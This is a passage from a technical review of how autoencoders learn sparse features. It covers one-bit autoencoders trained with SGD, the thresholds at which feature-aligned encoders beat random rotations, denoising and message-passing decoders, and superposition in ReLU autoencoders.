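The experiments train the encoder with SGD, but ordinary backpropagation doesn't work because the derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at the jump. Kögler and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which computes the output with the sign function but computes the gradient as if the activation were tanh(t/0.1). On sparse Gaussian data with d = 500 and p = 0.3, SGD reached the predicted error of 1 − 2r/π across the compression rates they tested. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend on exact gradients or on solving for the decoder at each step.

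Photographs are a harder test because their pixels are neither Gaussian nor independent. Shevchenko and colleagues first trained the network on unmasked greyscale CIFAR-10 images of airplanes. They whitened the images by applying a linear map that makes the covariance the identity. SGD again reached the Gaussian error.

Kögler and colleagues added sparsity by whitening images of dogs from CIFAR-10 and then setting random pixels to zero. The final error matched 1 − 2r/π, as if no pixels had been erased. They describe the masking level of 0.7 as the probability of erasing a pixel, although elsewhere in the paper p is the probability of keeping an entry. The predicted error is the same under both readings. They find that a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, describes the whitened pixels well. With that approximation, a feature-aligned encoder at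 r = 1 would have an error of about 0.65 if 70% of the pixels survived and 0.85 if 30% did. Both are far above 0.36, the value of 1 − 2r/π at r = 1.

They repeated the test on MNIST images of the digit zero. Of the 784 directions in that dataset, 179 have no variance, so whitening can equalise only the other 605. They corrected the Gaussian prediction for the missing directions, which puts a kink in the predicted curve at r ≈ 0.77, and the error again agreed with it.

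For both datasets, the researchers added altered copies of the images to the training set, 15 per image for CIFAR-10 and 10 for MNIST, to approximate training on the average loss. The results therefore don't describe a network trained with many passes over a small dataset. They also report only the error, which would be nearly the same for any encoder with perpendicular, well-spread rows, so they don't test whether the learned directions stayed close to their random start.

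## Which data and which decoders let the sparsity be captured?

For sparse Gaussian data, a one-bit autoencoder with a linear decoder has a lower error when its encoder is a random rotation than when it uses the true features. For other data, the true features can give the lower error. A different decoder can also exploit the sparsity while the encoder remains a random rotation. Kögler and colleagues study both possibilities.

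### When the aligned encoder wins

They compare two encoders, a random rotation and a feature-aligned one, on data whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance one. If r is below 1, each encoder has only n of the d rows. The decoder is a multiple of the encoder's transpose, so the error is again 1 − r·(E|⟨bᵢ, x⟩|)².

For a random rotation, ⟨bᵢ, x⟩ adds up many small independent terms, which makes it approximately normal whatever the distribution of the entries. Its average absolute value is therefore the same as for Gaussian data, √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and so is the error, 1 − 2r/π. For an aligned encoder, ⟨bᵢ, x⟩ is just one entry of the input, so the error is 1 − r(E|x₁|)². The aligned encoder therefore wins when

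E|x₁| > √(2/π).

For sparse Rademacher data, E|x₁| = p · 1/√p = √p, so the condition becomes p > 2/π ≈ 0.64. The same calculation gives thresholds for other distributions.

| Distribution of the nonzero entries | Aligned error at r = 1 | Aligned encoder wins when |
|---|---|---|
| Two values, +1/√p and −1/√p | 1 − p | p > 0.64 |
| Uniform on an interval around zero | 1 − 0.75p | p > 0.85 |
| Gaussian | 1 − 0.64p | never |
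| Laplace | 1 − 0.5p | never |

The aligned encoder has the lower error when the data are dense and the higher error when they are sparse. Its advantage above the threshold doesn't come from exploiting sparsity. At p = 1, every Rademacher entry is +1 or −1, so one bit describes it completely and the error at r = 1 is zero. As p falls, the zero entries add error, as they do in sparse Gaussian data.

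No choice of nonzero values can avoid this. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (E|x₁|)² is at most the probability that x₁ is nonzero, with equality only if all nonzero values have the same magnitude. Sparse Rademacher data are therefore the best case for the aligned encoder. Below p = 0.64, this encoder does worse than a random rotation on any data of this kind.

For sparse Gaussian data, the features are the directions in which the average absolute value is smallest, so a loss that rewards a large average favours moving away from them. Independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method for finding features in data with identity covariance, doesn't have this problem. As Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) explain in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, ICA looks for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian, and either an unusually small or an unusually large average can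 reveal such a direction.

### What SGD reaches

Kögler and colleagues prove both error formulas. The formula for the aligned encoder is exact, and the one for the random rotation holds in the limit of large d. They don't prove that training ends at either encoder, except in the sparse Gaussian case. For other data, they conjecture from simulations that SGD converges to whichever of the two has the lower error.

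The main test used sparse Rademacher data with d = 200 and r = 1. At p = 0.3 the trained encoder was a random rotation, and at p = 0.7 it was a permutation of the identity, up to signs that the decoder cancelled. The final errors followed 1 − 2/π below the threshold and 1 − p above it. The same switch occurred with d = 100 and nonzero values clustered around +1 and −1. The formula gives a threshold of about 0.79 for this data, and SGD found a random rotation at p = 0.6 and the features at p = 0.9.

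However, the comparison leaves out encoders between the two candidates, and some of these are better than both. Suppose we group the features of sparse Rademacher data into pairs and give each pair two hidden units, with weights (c, s) and (−s, c), where c² + s² = 1 and c is larger than s. The first unit still outputs the sign of the first entry whenever that entry is nonzero. When that entry is zero, the unit outputs the sign of the second entry instead of a random sign. The average of |⟨bᵢ, x⟩| is √p(c + (1 − p)s). The error is smallest when s/c = 1 − p, where it equals 1 − rp(1 + (1 − p)²).

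| p | Random rotation | Aligned | Aligned, with a small second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Kögler and colleagues call the aligned solution the global minimum for p above 0.64, but this calculation shows that it is the global minimum only if p = 1. SGD switches between two solutions at p = 0.64, but some alignment lowers the error even below that threshold, since paired encoders beat random rotations down to p ≈ 0.52.

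The straight-through estimator may explain why SGD ends at exact alignment anyway. The steep tanh it uses for gradients outputs values near zero for inputs near zero. When a unit's main entry is zero, the ideal output would be zero, so the computed gradient shrinks the second weight to bring the output closer to that. But a real sign unit always outputs +1 or −1, so shrinking the weight only discards information about the second entry. If so, the clean permutation matrices above the threshold come partly from the gradient approximation, not from the loss alone.

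### The staircase

When p is above the threshold, SGD plateaus before it learns the features. For sparse Rademacher data with p = 0.8, d = 200 and r = 1, the error quickly falls to about 0.36, the value for a random rotation, stays there for a long time, and then drops to 0.2. Kögler and colleagues found the same pattern at p = 1, where the final drop takes the error to zero.

To see why the plateau is so flat, consider a row that has cosine c with one feature and spreads the rest of its weight over many others. For small c, the average of |⟨b, x⟩| is approximately

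√(2/π) · [1 + (3 − 1/p)c⁴/24].

At p = 0.8, giving every row a cosine of c with its own feature lowers the error by only about 0.09c⁴. There is no c² term because the covariance is the same in every direction, and no c³ term because the data are symmetric. At d = 200, a typical cosine is 0.07, which lowers the error by about two millionths.

The slope is proportional to c³, so a row that starts with c ≈ 1/√d needs a time proportional to d to turn toward a feature under gradient flow. In a linear autoencoder, the time is only logarithmic. The estimate for the one-bit model treats each row separately and ignores mini-batch noise and the straight-through estimator, so it's only a rough guide to actual training.

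Kögler and colleagues observe that the plateau gets longer as p falls toward the threshold. They suggest that erasing more entries makes the gradient noisier, so SGD has more trouble finding a direction that leads to the features. The slope also gets slightly smaller, as the factor 3 − 1/p falls from 2 at p = 1 to 1.43 at p = 0.64, which would lengthen the plateau by about 40%. This factor stays positive down to p = 1/3, so it can't explain why SGD stops finding the features at 0.64.

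Nobody has proved how long the escape takes in this model. Kögler and colleagues think their proof for sparse Gaussian data could be adapted to follow SGD as far as the plateau, but that analyzing the escape would probably require new tools. One obstacle is that the proof covers only a fixed training time, whereas the escape time probably grows with d. The proof also discards the small terms that distinguish one input direction from another, and those terms would have to drive the escape.

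### Escape times in related models

The closest theory is Ricci and colleagues' analysis of ICA on data with identity covariance that are Gaussian in every direction except one. The loss again depends on the alignment c only through c⁴ and higher terms, so training starts with a long search that makes almost no progress. SGD that sees each sample once needs slightly more than d³ samples to find the non-Gaussian direction, or about 8 million for d = 200, ignoring constants.

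Averaging the loss over many directions around the current one reduces the required sample size to about d², or 40,000. But this works only if the researcher chooses a measure of non-Gaussianity that suits the data, which in practice requires knowing the answer in advance.

Real data may require fewer samples. FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs about d⁴ samples in this model, but it found a non-Gaussian direction in patches of ImageNet photographs with only 2d². Ricci and colleagues attribute the difference to images being strongly non-Gaussian. Sparse Rademacher data also differ from their model because every feature is a non-Gaussian direction, so the d³ figure may not apply to the one-bit autoencoder.

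Escape from the plateau is much faster when the loss has a c² term. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) calculates the escape time for networks with quadratic activations. The networks' alignment with the target grows exponentially on the plateau, so the escape time grows only logarithmically as the initial alignment shrinks.

Extra variance in one direction can have the same effect in an autoencoder. In the two-factor data of Conde Mendes and colleagues, a single neuron with a suitable activation learns the high-variance factor in time proportional to log d. Its alignment with that factor then pulls it toward the hidden factor, which doesn't show up in the covariance. Which activations work depends on how the factors are related. If the hidden factor is correlated with the square of the high-variance one, a ReLU neuron learns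 it in logarithmic time and a tanh neuron doesn't. The reverse is true if the first power it correlates with is the cube. A neuron with a purely quadratic activation needs time at least of order √d to learn either factor.

Independent features with equal variance offer no such shortcut, because no direction stands out in the covariance.

### Denoising the output

A better decoder can lower the error without any escape. Kögler and colleagues add a function f after the linear decoder and apply it separately to each output entry:

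x̂ = f(A·sign(Bx)).

Suppose B is a random rotation, or n rows of one, and A is its transpose. For large d, each entry of A·sign(Bx) then behaves like

μx₁ + σg,  with μ = r√(2/π) and σ² = r(1 − 2r/π),

where x₁ is the true entry and g is independent standard Gaussian noise. Here σ is a noise level, not the activation function.

Both constants follow from simple geometry. The inner product of BᵀSign(Bx) with x is the sum of the n values |⟨bᵢ, x⟩|, which is about n√(2/π). Since x has squared length of about d, the output contains x multiplied by r√(2/π). The squared length of the output is n, or r per entry, and subtracting μ² leaves σ². To show that the remainder acts as Gaussian noise, which is harder, Kögler and colleagues use a theorem from *Estimation in Rotationally Invariant Generalized Linear Models via Approximate Message Passing* (Venkataramanan, Kögler and Mondelli, 2021).

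The decoder's remaining task is to estimate x₁ from a noisy reading y. The function with the lowest squared error is the posterior mean, the average value of x₁ among all cases that produce that reading:

f*(y) = E[x₁ | μx₁ + σg = y].

For dense Gaussian data, the posterior mean f* multiplies y by a constant, so it has no advantage over a linear decoder. For sparse data, f* shrinks small readings by a larger fraction than large ones, because a small reading is probably noise around a zero entry, whereas a large one almost certainly comes from a nonzero entry. At r = 1 and p = 0.4, the best linear decoder turns a reading of 0.3 into 0.24 and a reading of 2 into 1.60, while f* turns them into 0.07 and 1.96.

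The function f does not help an aligned encoder, because each of its code bits determines one output entry and f therefore receives only two possible values. For symmetric data, a linear decoder already assigns these values the best outputs. For sparse Gaussian data at r = 1, the formulas give the following errors.

| p | Aligned encoder, with or without f | Random rotation, linear decoder | Random rotation, with f* |
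|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

With f*, the error does fall as the data get sparser, although no hidden unit matches a feature. So interpretability researchers can't conclude that the encoder has found the features of sparse data just because the autoencoder reconstructs the data well.

Training also reaches this solution. With d = 100 and p = 0.4, Kögler and colleagues used SGD to train both matrices and the three constants in f(y) = α₁y + α₂tanh(α₃y). The encoder's rows became perpendicular, the decoder became proportional to the encoder's transpose, and the error matched the prediction for a random rotation followed by f*.

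For sparse Rademacher data, f* is closer to a smoothed staircase with levels at −1/√p, 0 and 1/√p, so the experiments used a more flexible function. SGD again learned a random rotation below a threshold value of p and the features above it, but the threshold rose from 0.64 to about 0.67. The better decoder makes alignment slightly less common because it lowers the error of random rotations and leaves that of the aligned encoder unchanged. Above the new threshold, the error still falls in steps during training. At p = 0.9, it first stays at the value for a denoised random rotation and then falls to 0.1.

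### How the decoder knows the features

The encoder need not depend on the features here because the decoder applies f to each input coordinate separately, and in these data the coordinates are the features. If we rotate the data so that each feature is spread over many coordinates, each coordinate becomes approximately Gaussian, f* becomes almost linear, and nearly all of the gain disappears. To exploit the sparsity, the decoder would then need another matrix after f, and training would have to learn the feature directions in that matrix.

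The image experiment has a related limitation, because Kögler and colleagues fixed the encoder at a random rotation and trained only A and f. They again used whitened and randomly masked CIFAR-10 images, whose sparsity is in the coordinates. With f in the decoder, the error was lower on masked images with p = 0.4 than on unmasked ones, and both errors matched the predictions for Laplace-distributed pixels. This shows that a decoder can exploit the sparsity of masked images from a random code, but not what encoder SGD would learn from them. They did train both matrices on synthetic data with independent sparse Laplace entries, and the error was the same.

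### Decoders with several layers

One pass through f doesn't extract all the information in the bits. The decoder can then apply B to its estimate, check whether the resulting signs match the code, and use any mismatches to improve the estimate.

Approximate message passing is a family of algorithms that repeat this check. The version of Venkataramanan and colleagues handles random matrices with any singular values, as long as their singular vectors are uniformly random. Each round works as follows:

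1. Map the current values for the code units back to the input space with Bᵀ.
2. Denoise each entry with a function suited to the data.
3. Apply B to the new estimate, and combine the result with the observed bits to update the values for the code units.

The algorithm also subtracts multiples of earlier estimates to stop errors from previous rounds from building up in a way that depends on B. Each estimate before denoising is then again the true signal times a constant, plus Gaussian noise, and a short recursion predicts the noise level. The linear decoder followed by f is the first round of this algorithm.

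Venkataramanan and colleagues tested it on a sparse 225 × 225 greyscale image in which about 17% of the pixels were not black. They recovered the image from the signs of random mixtures of its pixels. At 0.8 bits per pixel, the reconstruction was visibly better than that of a gradient-based method, but above 1.5 bits per pixel numerical instability prevented further improvement. The experiment trained no encoder, so the gain came entirely from the decoder, which assumed a distribution for the pixels.

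Kögler and colleagues turned two rounds of an iterative algorithm into a decoder with three matrices, trainable denoising functions and connections that carry earlier estimates forward. On sparse Gaussian data with p = 0.3 and d = 500, it had a lower error than the decoder with a single denoising function f, which had a lower error than the linear decoder. The three-matrix decoder came close to the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest that any decoder could reach with a randomly rotated encoder. A different encoder might allow a lower error.

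In this experiment, Kögler and colleagues set the decoder's matrices to B or its transpose and trained only the denoising functions and the weights that combine the estimates. Training the matrices as well gave similar errors but took longer. But an ordinary deep, fully connected decoder did no better than the single function f. They attribute this to the difficulty of training such networks with SGD, since a sufficiently large one could represent a better decoder. On this explanation, the optimiser prevents the network from using information that the code contains.

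A later theorem supports the idea that the right architecture makes the denoising functions learnable. Karan, Shah and colleagues (2024) show in *Unrolled denoising networks provably learn optimal Bayesian inference* that gradient descent can learn the best denoiser for each round from examples, even when the data distribution isn't specified. They study linear measurements with a fixed Gaussian matrix, not one-bit codes, and assume that each entry of the data has a smooth distribution. This excludes the sparse Gaussian and sparse Rademacher data considered here, which contain exact zeros.

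## What does an autoencoder with a ReLU output do with sparse features?

In the one-bit autoencoder, a function applied separately to each output entry could exploit sparsity even when the encoder was a random rotation. A ReLU with a trainable bias is a simpler function of the same kind. Elhage and colleagues put one at the output of a tied autoencoder that is otherwise linear:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

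W has n rows and d columns, and column wᵢ is the direction that stores feature i in the code. Output i is

x̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ + bᵢ).

The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is interference from other active features. The network represents feature i if the length of wᵢ is close to 1 and has dropped it if the length is close to 0.

As in a linear autoencoder, rotating the code and the decoder together leaves the output unchanged, so the loss does not favor matching individual hidden units to features. Each output entry again corresponds to one feature by construction, so training determines only which features get a direction and how those directions overlap.

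### Dense features and sparse features

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with a code of size two on five features of decreasing importance. With dense data, the network stored the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. At p = 0.2 it stored four features as two pairs of opposite vectors and dropped the fifth. At p = 0.1 it stored all five, with their vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks with 20 features and a code of size 5, or 80 features and a code of size 20, showed the same progression. Without the ReLU, the network kept the n most important features at every p.

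The smallest example has two equally important features and a code of size one. One option is to store just the first feature, with W = (1, 0), and always output the mean of the second. The squared error is then the variance of one feature, p/3 − p²/4. The other option is to store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. If only the first feature is active, with value u, the second output is −u before the ReLU and 0 after it, so the reconstruction is perfect. If both are active, the smaller value is subtracted from the larger one and its own output is 0, so the squared error is twice the square of the smaller value. This averages 1/3 when both are active, or p²/3 over all inputs. Storing both features is therefore better when p is below 4/7.

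Elhage and colleagues compared such arrangements with a formula and by training models, varying the sparsity and relative importance of the features. As these varied, the best arrangement switched abruptly. They call this switch a phase change.

With 400 equally important features and a code of size 30, the networks used one dimension per feature for dense data. Over a wide range of sparser data, they used half a dimension per feature by placing pairs of features in opposite directions. Between these two ranges, some feature vectors formed tetrahedra or triangles, which give each feature 3/4 or 2/3 of a dimension. For still sparser data, pentagons and other shapes appeared that give each feature less than half a dimension. Separate shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neat geometry is partly specific to the toy model.

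The geometry also depends on how often features fire, separately and together. When five features formed a pentagon at p = 0.05, making one of them about 2.5 times rarer than the rest caused the network to drop it and store the other four as opposite pairs. The network tends to give perpendicular directions to features that always fire together and opposite directions to features that never do. If there isn't room to store two correlated features separately, it stores only their leading principal component.

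### How the bias and the ReLU remove interference

In the pentagon, a negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive interference. Suppose the five vectors have length one and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, output 1 is 1, the outputs of its two neighbours are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative values. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the interference at the neighbours, but it would reduce the correct output to 0.69. Lengthening the vectors compensates for this. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the network reproduces this input exactly.

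Other inputs come out less well with the same weights.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.28, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0) |

A strongly negative bias distorts weak features, so trained networks end up with a slightly negative bias that leaves some interference. The last row shows a worse failure, in which the network misses both active features and outputs one that is absent. Sparsity makes such inputs rare. Two or more of the five features are active in 2% of inputs at p = 0.05, compared with 81% at p = 0.5.

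Some of these errors would occur with any decoder. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of red, green and blue stored as three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so a dark red with components (1/3, 0, 0) has the same code as a salmon with components (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two components can be nonzero, the salmon is ruled out and the code is unambiguous.

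### Why random-looking overlaps are enough

In a large network, each output receives interference from many features, and the exact geometry matters much less. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, trained autoencoders with up to 8,192 inputs on equally important features. They left the encoder and decoder untied and used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

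As the networks grew, every output came to behave in the same way. The diagonal entries of the combined matrix AB became nearly equal, as did the biases, which were all negative. In a network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases −0.18 ± 0.01. The off-diagonal entries looked like random noise. Because no small group of them dominated, the total interference at each output was close to Gaussian, and each output computed approximately

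x̂ᵢ = ReLU(a(xᵢ + ν) + b),

where ν is Gaussian noise. Its mean can be absorbed into the bias, so only three numbers matter: the gain a, the bias b and the standard deviation σ of the noise. Two networks with entirely different overlaps have the same loss if these three numbers agree.

Training can choose a and b freely, but the size of the code limits how small σ can be. For tied weights, the limit follows from a short calculation. Scale the vectors to length one, so that WᵀW has ones on its diagonal. This matrix has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to d, so their squares add up to at least d²/n. The same number is the sum of all the squared entries. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal and averaging over rows leaves squared overlaps of at least d/n − 1 per feature. Multiplying by the variance of an input entry gives

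σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(d/n − 1).

Cowsik and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for untied weights. It is a version of the Welch bound, a classical result about how close to perpendicular a set of vectors can be. Vectors of equal length attain it when they form a tight frame, which means that all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal and the vectors cover every direction of the code evenly.

When compression is strong, independent random vectors come close to the bound without any training. Their squared overlaps add up to about d/n per feature instead of d/n − 1, which makes the noise variance 11% higher than the minimum at r = 0.1 and twice the minimum at r = 0.5. So a network with strong compression can do well with directions unrelated to the data, provided it learns a suitable gain and bias.

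To confirm that the details don't matter, Cowsik and colleagues built a set of weights by hand. They started from a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 and whose rows are perpendicular, and used n of its d rows to construct a combined matrix that attains the bound. Plotted as an image, this matrix has a repeating pattern like a Persian rug, while the matrices from training look noisy. After they optimised a and b, its loss was essentially the same as that of the trained networks. Training had therefore found weights about as good as any that treat all features alike, although this doesn't rule out better weights that treat them differently.

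For very sparse data, the loss per feature stays near p/3 when r is much smaller than p, and falls to about p²/r, up to logarithmic factors, when r is much larger than p. The code therefore needs many more dimensions than there are active features (pd on average) to reach the lower loss. Cowsik and colleagues show that replacing the ReLU with any other function of a single output would reduce the loss by at most a constant factor, again up to logarithmic factors. This limit does not apply to iterative decoders, because they use all the outputs together.

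### Narrow codes leave features out

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found that at some code sizes a network treats equally important features differently from one another. They returned to tied weights and trained networks on d = 10,000 features, of which k = 50 were active on average, so p was 0.005. Active features had values drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. They varied only the code size n.

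With small codes, some features had vectors of length about 1 and the rest had vectors of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished one feature from another. As the code grew, the first group grew too, until every feature had a vector of nearly the same length. Guo and colleagues call these outcomes partial and full representation. Their term for the code size at which the change occurs is the critical width.

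To count the represented features, they use the participation ratio

M = (Σᵢ‖wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ‖wᵢ‖⁴.

If K vectors have the same length and the others are zero, M equals K. In the trained networks, M was always greater than n. So although a narrow network drops many features, it still represents the ones it keeps in superposition, with overlapping vectors.

Each feature poses a trade-off. Dropping it costs a fixed amount, its variance, which here is about 4p/3 = 0.0067. Representing it costs less if interference is low, but it adds interference to all the other represented features. When interference is approximately Gaussian and all features are represented, the formula for very sparse data gives an average loss per feature of

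L ≈ (2/3)(k²/(nd)) ln(d/k).

For these values that is about 0.88/n, which equals the cost of dropping a feature at n ≈ 133. The critical width is twice as large, because a network that represents one more feature also pays for the extra interference at the rest. If the network represents a fraction f of the features, its loss relative to representing none is approximately

(133/n)f² + (1 − f).

This is lowest at f = n/265 for n up to 265, where f reaches 1. The estimated critical width is therefore k ln(d/k), or about 265. The scaling with k and d is more reliable than the constant factor, which depends on the distribution of the active values.

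| Code size n | Share of features represented | Loss relative to representing none |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 130 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 265 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 530 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.13 |

Below the critical width, enlarging the code lowers the loss only slowly, because most of the loss comes from dropped features. Above that width, all of the loss comes from interference and falls roughly as 1/n. Making the input less sparse by doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the loss of a very narrow network but nearly quadruples the loss of a wide one.

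These formulas are only rough at this size. They predict a constant M/n below the critical width, but in the trained networks M/n peaked near the transition. Guo and colleagues treat networks with n of at least 350 as fully representing the data, which is somewhat above 265. When they minimised the approximate loss numerically instead of using the simplified formula, the results matched both the number of represented features and the trained loss well. For wide codes the predicted loss was slightly too high, because trained networks have fewer large positive interference values than a Gaussian distribution would give. Only positive interference can pass through the ReLU, so having fewer of these values lowers the loss.

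Networks trained from ten random seeds had almost the same loss and the same M, and extending training from 30,000 to 50,000 steps changed nothing.

If some features fire more often than others, the network represents the common ones first and gives them more room in the code, so they receive less interference. Making the firing probabilities more unequal raised the critical width but lowered the loss. The division into two groups disappeared only when the probability of the i-th most common feature fell faster than about 1/i.

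In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) had already found the 1/n law for wide codes across many distributions of feature frequency. They also fitted the losses of four families of open language models and found that the width-dependent part falls as n to the power −0.91.

### What the best weights could achieve

The results from trained networks don't prove how well the architecture can do at best. Two theoretical papers from 2026 address that question without analysing training.

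Ivanitskiy and colleagues take W as given and choose the bias to suit it. Their inputs contain only zeros and ones, and success means that the nonzero outputs are exactly the active features, whatever their values. Suppose the vectors have length one and each feature fires with probability p. With the bias in their proof, output i before the ReLU is

(xᵢ − ½) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩(xⱼ − p).

The first part is +½ for an active feature and −½ for an inactive one, so the network succeeds whenever the sum stays below ½ in absolute value at every output. For a tight frame with small overlaps, this happens with high probability if the average number of active features, k, is well below n/ln d. The code therefore needs somewhat more than k ln d dimensions, which resembles the critical width of Guo and colleagues. A similar formula appears in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from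 few measurements.

The explicit guarantee is much weaker than the scaling suggests. For d = 10,000 and k = 50, the theorem guarantees recovery of the active set with 90% probability only if the code has at least 4,900 dimensions, while the critical width is about 265. One reason is that the theorem requires all 10,000 outputs to be correct at once, whereas a network trained on squared error can make occasional mistakes and still have a low loss.

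Requiring success for every possible set of active features is harder still. Overlaps are typically about 1/√n in size, and in a random set they mostly cancel. But some sets contain features that all overlap with a given one in the same direction, and about √n of these are enough to make it look active when it isn't, or inactive when it is. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the limit on set size is of order √n when all the overlaps have the same absolute value. For 50 such vectors in 25 dimensions, the overlaps are ±1/7 and the network can recover every set of up to three features. It can also recover some larger sets, including one of six features shown in the paper.

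In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) instead bound the lowest squared error. They replace the ReLU and bias with an odd power such as t³ and use inputs equally likely to be positive or negative. Cubing also suppresses interference, since it leaves a signal of 1 unchanged but reduces an overlap of 0.1 to 0.001.

They measure how far the network can reduce the error below that of always outputting zero. If the directions don't overlap, the reduction is at most of order pn. With overlapping directions and the cubic activation, it is of order pn³ if p is below n⁻³ and there are more than n³ features. For a code of size 10, overlap therefore makes the reduction about 100 times larger, up to constants, when p is below 0.001. For denser data, the upper and lower bounds no longer match, so the best achievable error is unknown.

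The proof needs vectors with unusually uniform overlaps, which Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner construct using arithmetic in finite fields. They think gradient descent is unlikely to converge to anything so structured. However, their numerical optimisation, with 6,000 features and codes of size 10 and 15, showed the predicted dependence on p for very sparse data, so training may reach a similar error by other means.

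| Work | Best possible weights | Weights that training finds |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | formulas for a few candidate arrangements in very small networks | final arrangements in small networks |
| Cowsik and colleagues | best loss among weights that treat all features alike | loss and weight statistics of large networks |
| Guo and colleagues | approximate loss, minimised over the number of represented features | number of represented features, loss and overlaps |
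| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | recovery for a given W with a suitable bias | none |
| Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner | upper and lower bounds for power activations | a numerical check at small sizes |

### How much of this is implicit bias?

The bottleneck and the loss explain most of the compression in this model. The code is too small to give every feature its own dimension, and the loss determines whether dropping a feature adds more error than the interference from keeping it. Guo and colleagues predicted how many features a trained network represents by minimising an approximate loss, without considering the path of training. Cowsik and colleagues built weights by hand that match the loss of trained networks. In large networks with equally important features, gradient descent mostly just finds a good minimum. Small networks can get stuck in worse arrangements that depend on the starting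 weights.

An explicit penalty can also change how many features the network represents. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 features and codes of 10 to 100 dimensions, adding a term that either shrank all the vectors or pulled their lengths toward one. With strong shrinkage, the networks represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions, while pulling the lengths toward one made them represent nearly all the features. A researcher who finds little superposition in a network trained with weight decay therefore can't attribute it to the data or the optimiser alone. Guo and colleagues used no weight decay, so it can't explain the partial representation they found.

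When the features are all equivalent and the code is too narrow, the loss determines how many features to drop but not which ones. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, every vector started with length one, so the random starting directions and the order of the training samples must have determined which vectors vanished. Rotating the code does not change the loss either, and in large networks individual overlaps barely affect it.

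Gradient descent also usually fails to find the best bias for a dropped feature. The best output is the feature's mean, which requires a positive bias, but in trained networks the bias usually ends up negative. The output is then always zero, so the gradient with respect to the bias vanishes and training can't correct it. At p = 0.005 this adds only about 0.4% to the feature's loss.

Good reconstruction of sparse features is not evidence that training has moved the directions away from their random start. As a control, Guo and colleagues froze every direction at its random starting value, gave all the vectors one shared length and all the biases one shared value, and trained only those two numbers. The ordinary network has about ten million trainable weights at n = 1,000, yet the two loss curves had a similar shape as the code size varied. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*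 (2026) builds a fixed random projection into a related network as its embedding and trains the rest. That network still learns all 1,024 features.

Training does move the vectors somewhat. Guo and colleagues also trained a version in which the vectors shared a single length but could turn freely. This version closely matched the ordinary network for wide codes, and the variance of its overlaps fell from the random value, 1/n, to the Welch bound. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the overlaps among the most strongly represented features were much closer to uniform after training.

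However, random vectors need to turn very little to reach the Welch bound. The nearest tight frame keeps their singular vectors and makes the singular values equal, just as the nearest orthonormal encoder did in the one-bit model. When n is much smaller than d, the average cosine similarity between the random vectors and this frame is about 1 − r/8. For d = 10,000 and n = 1,000, that is 0.99. Training could turn the vectors further, since it also reduces the positive interference that gets through the ReLU, and Adam or mini-batch noise could rotate the whole code without changing the loss.

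There seems to be no published measurement of the actual cosine for this model.

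## How much do the starting weights decide which solution a ReLU autoencoder reaches?

Runs by Guo and colleagues showed that large ReLU autoencoders with interchangeable features reach almost the same loss from any random start. The starting weights matter much more in small networks, where they can determine whether the network stores all its features or permanently leaves one out. In networks with spare neurons, they can also determine which features share a neuron.

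### Jumps during training

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the arrangement of the features changes abruptly during training. They tracked each feature's dimensionality,

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

which is the fraction of a code dimension that feature i has to itself. In a network whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, some features jumped from one dimensionality to another during training, and some swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at each jump. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curve of a larger network consists of many small jumps like these.

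Another experiment used a three-dimensional code and six features in two groups, where the features in each group always fired together. Training went through distinct stages, each changing the arrangement of the feature vectors in a simple geometric way. The published run ended with the six vectors at the corners of an octahedron, but other runs took different routes.

They also found that gradient descent has trouble moving from one geometry to another, especially with a code of size two. They therefore trained each of these models several times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

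### The plateaus are polygons

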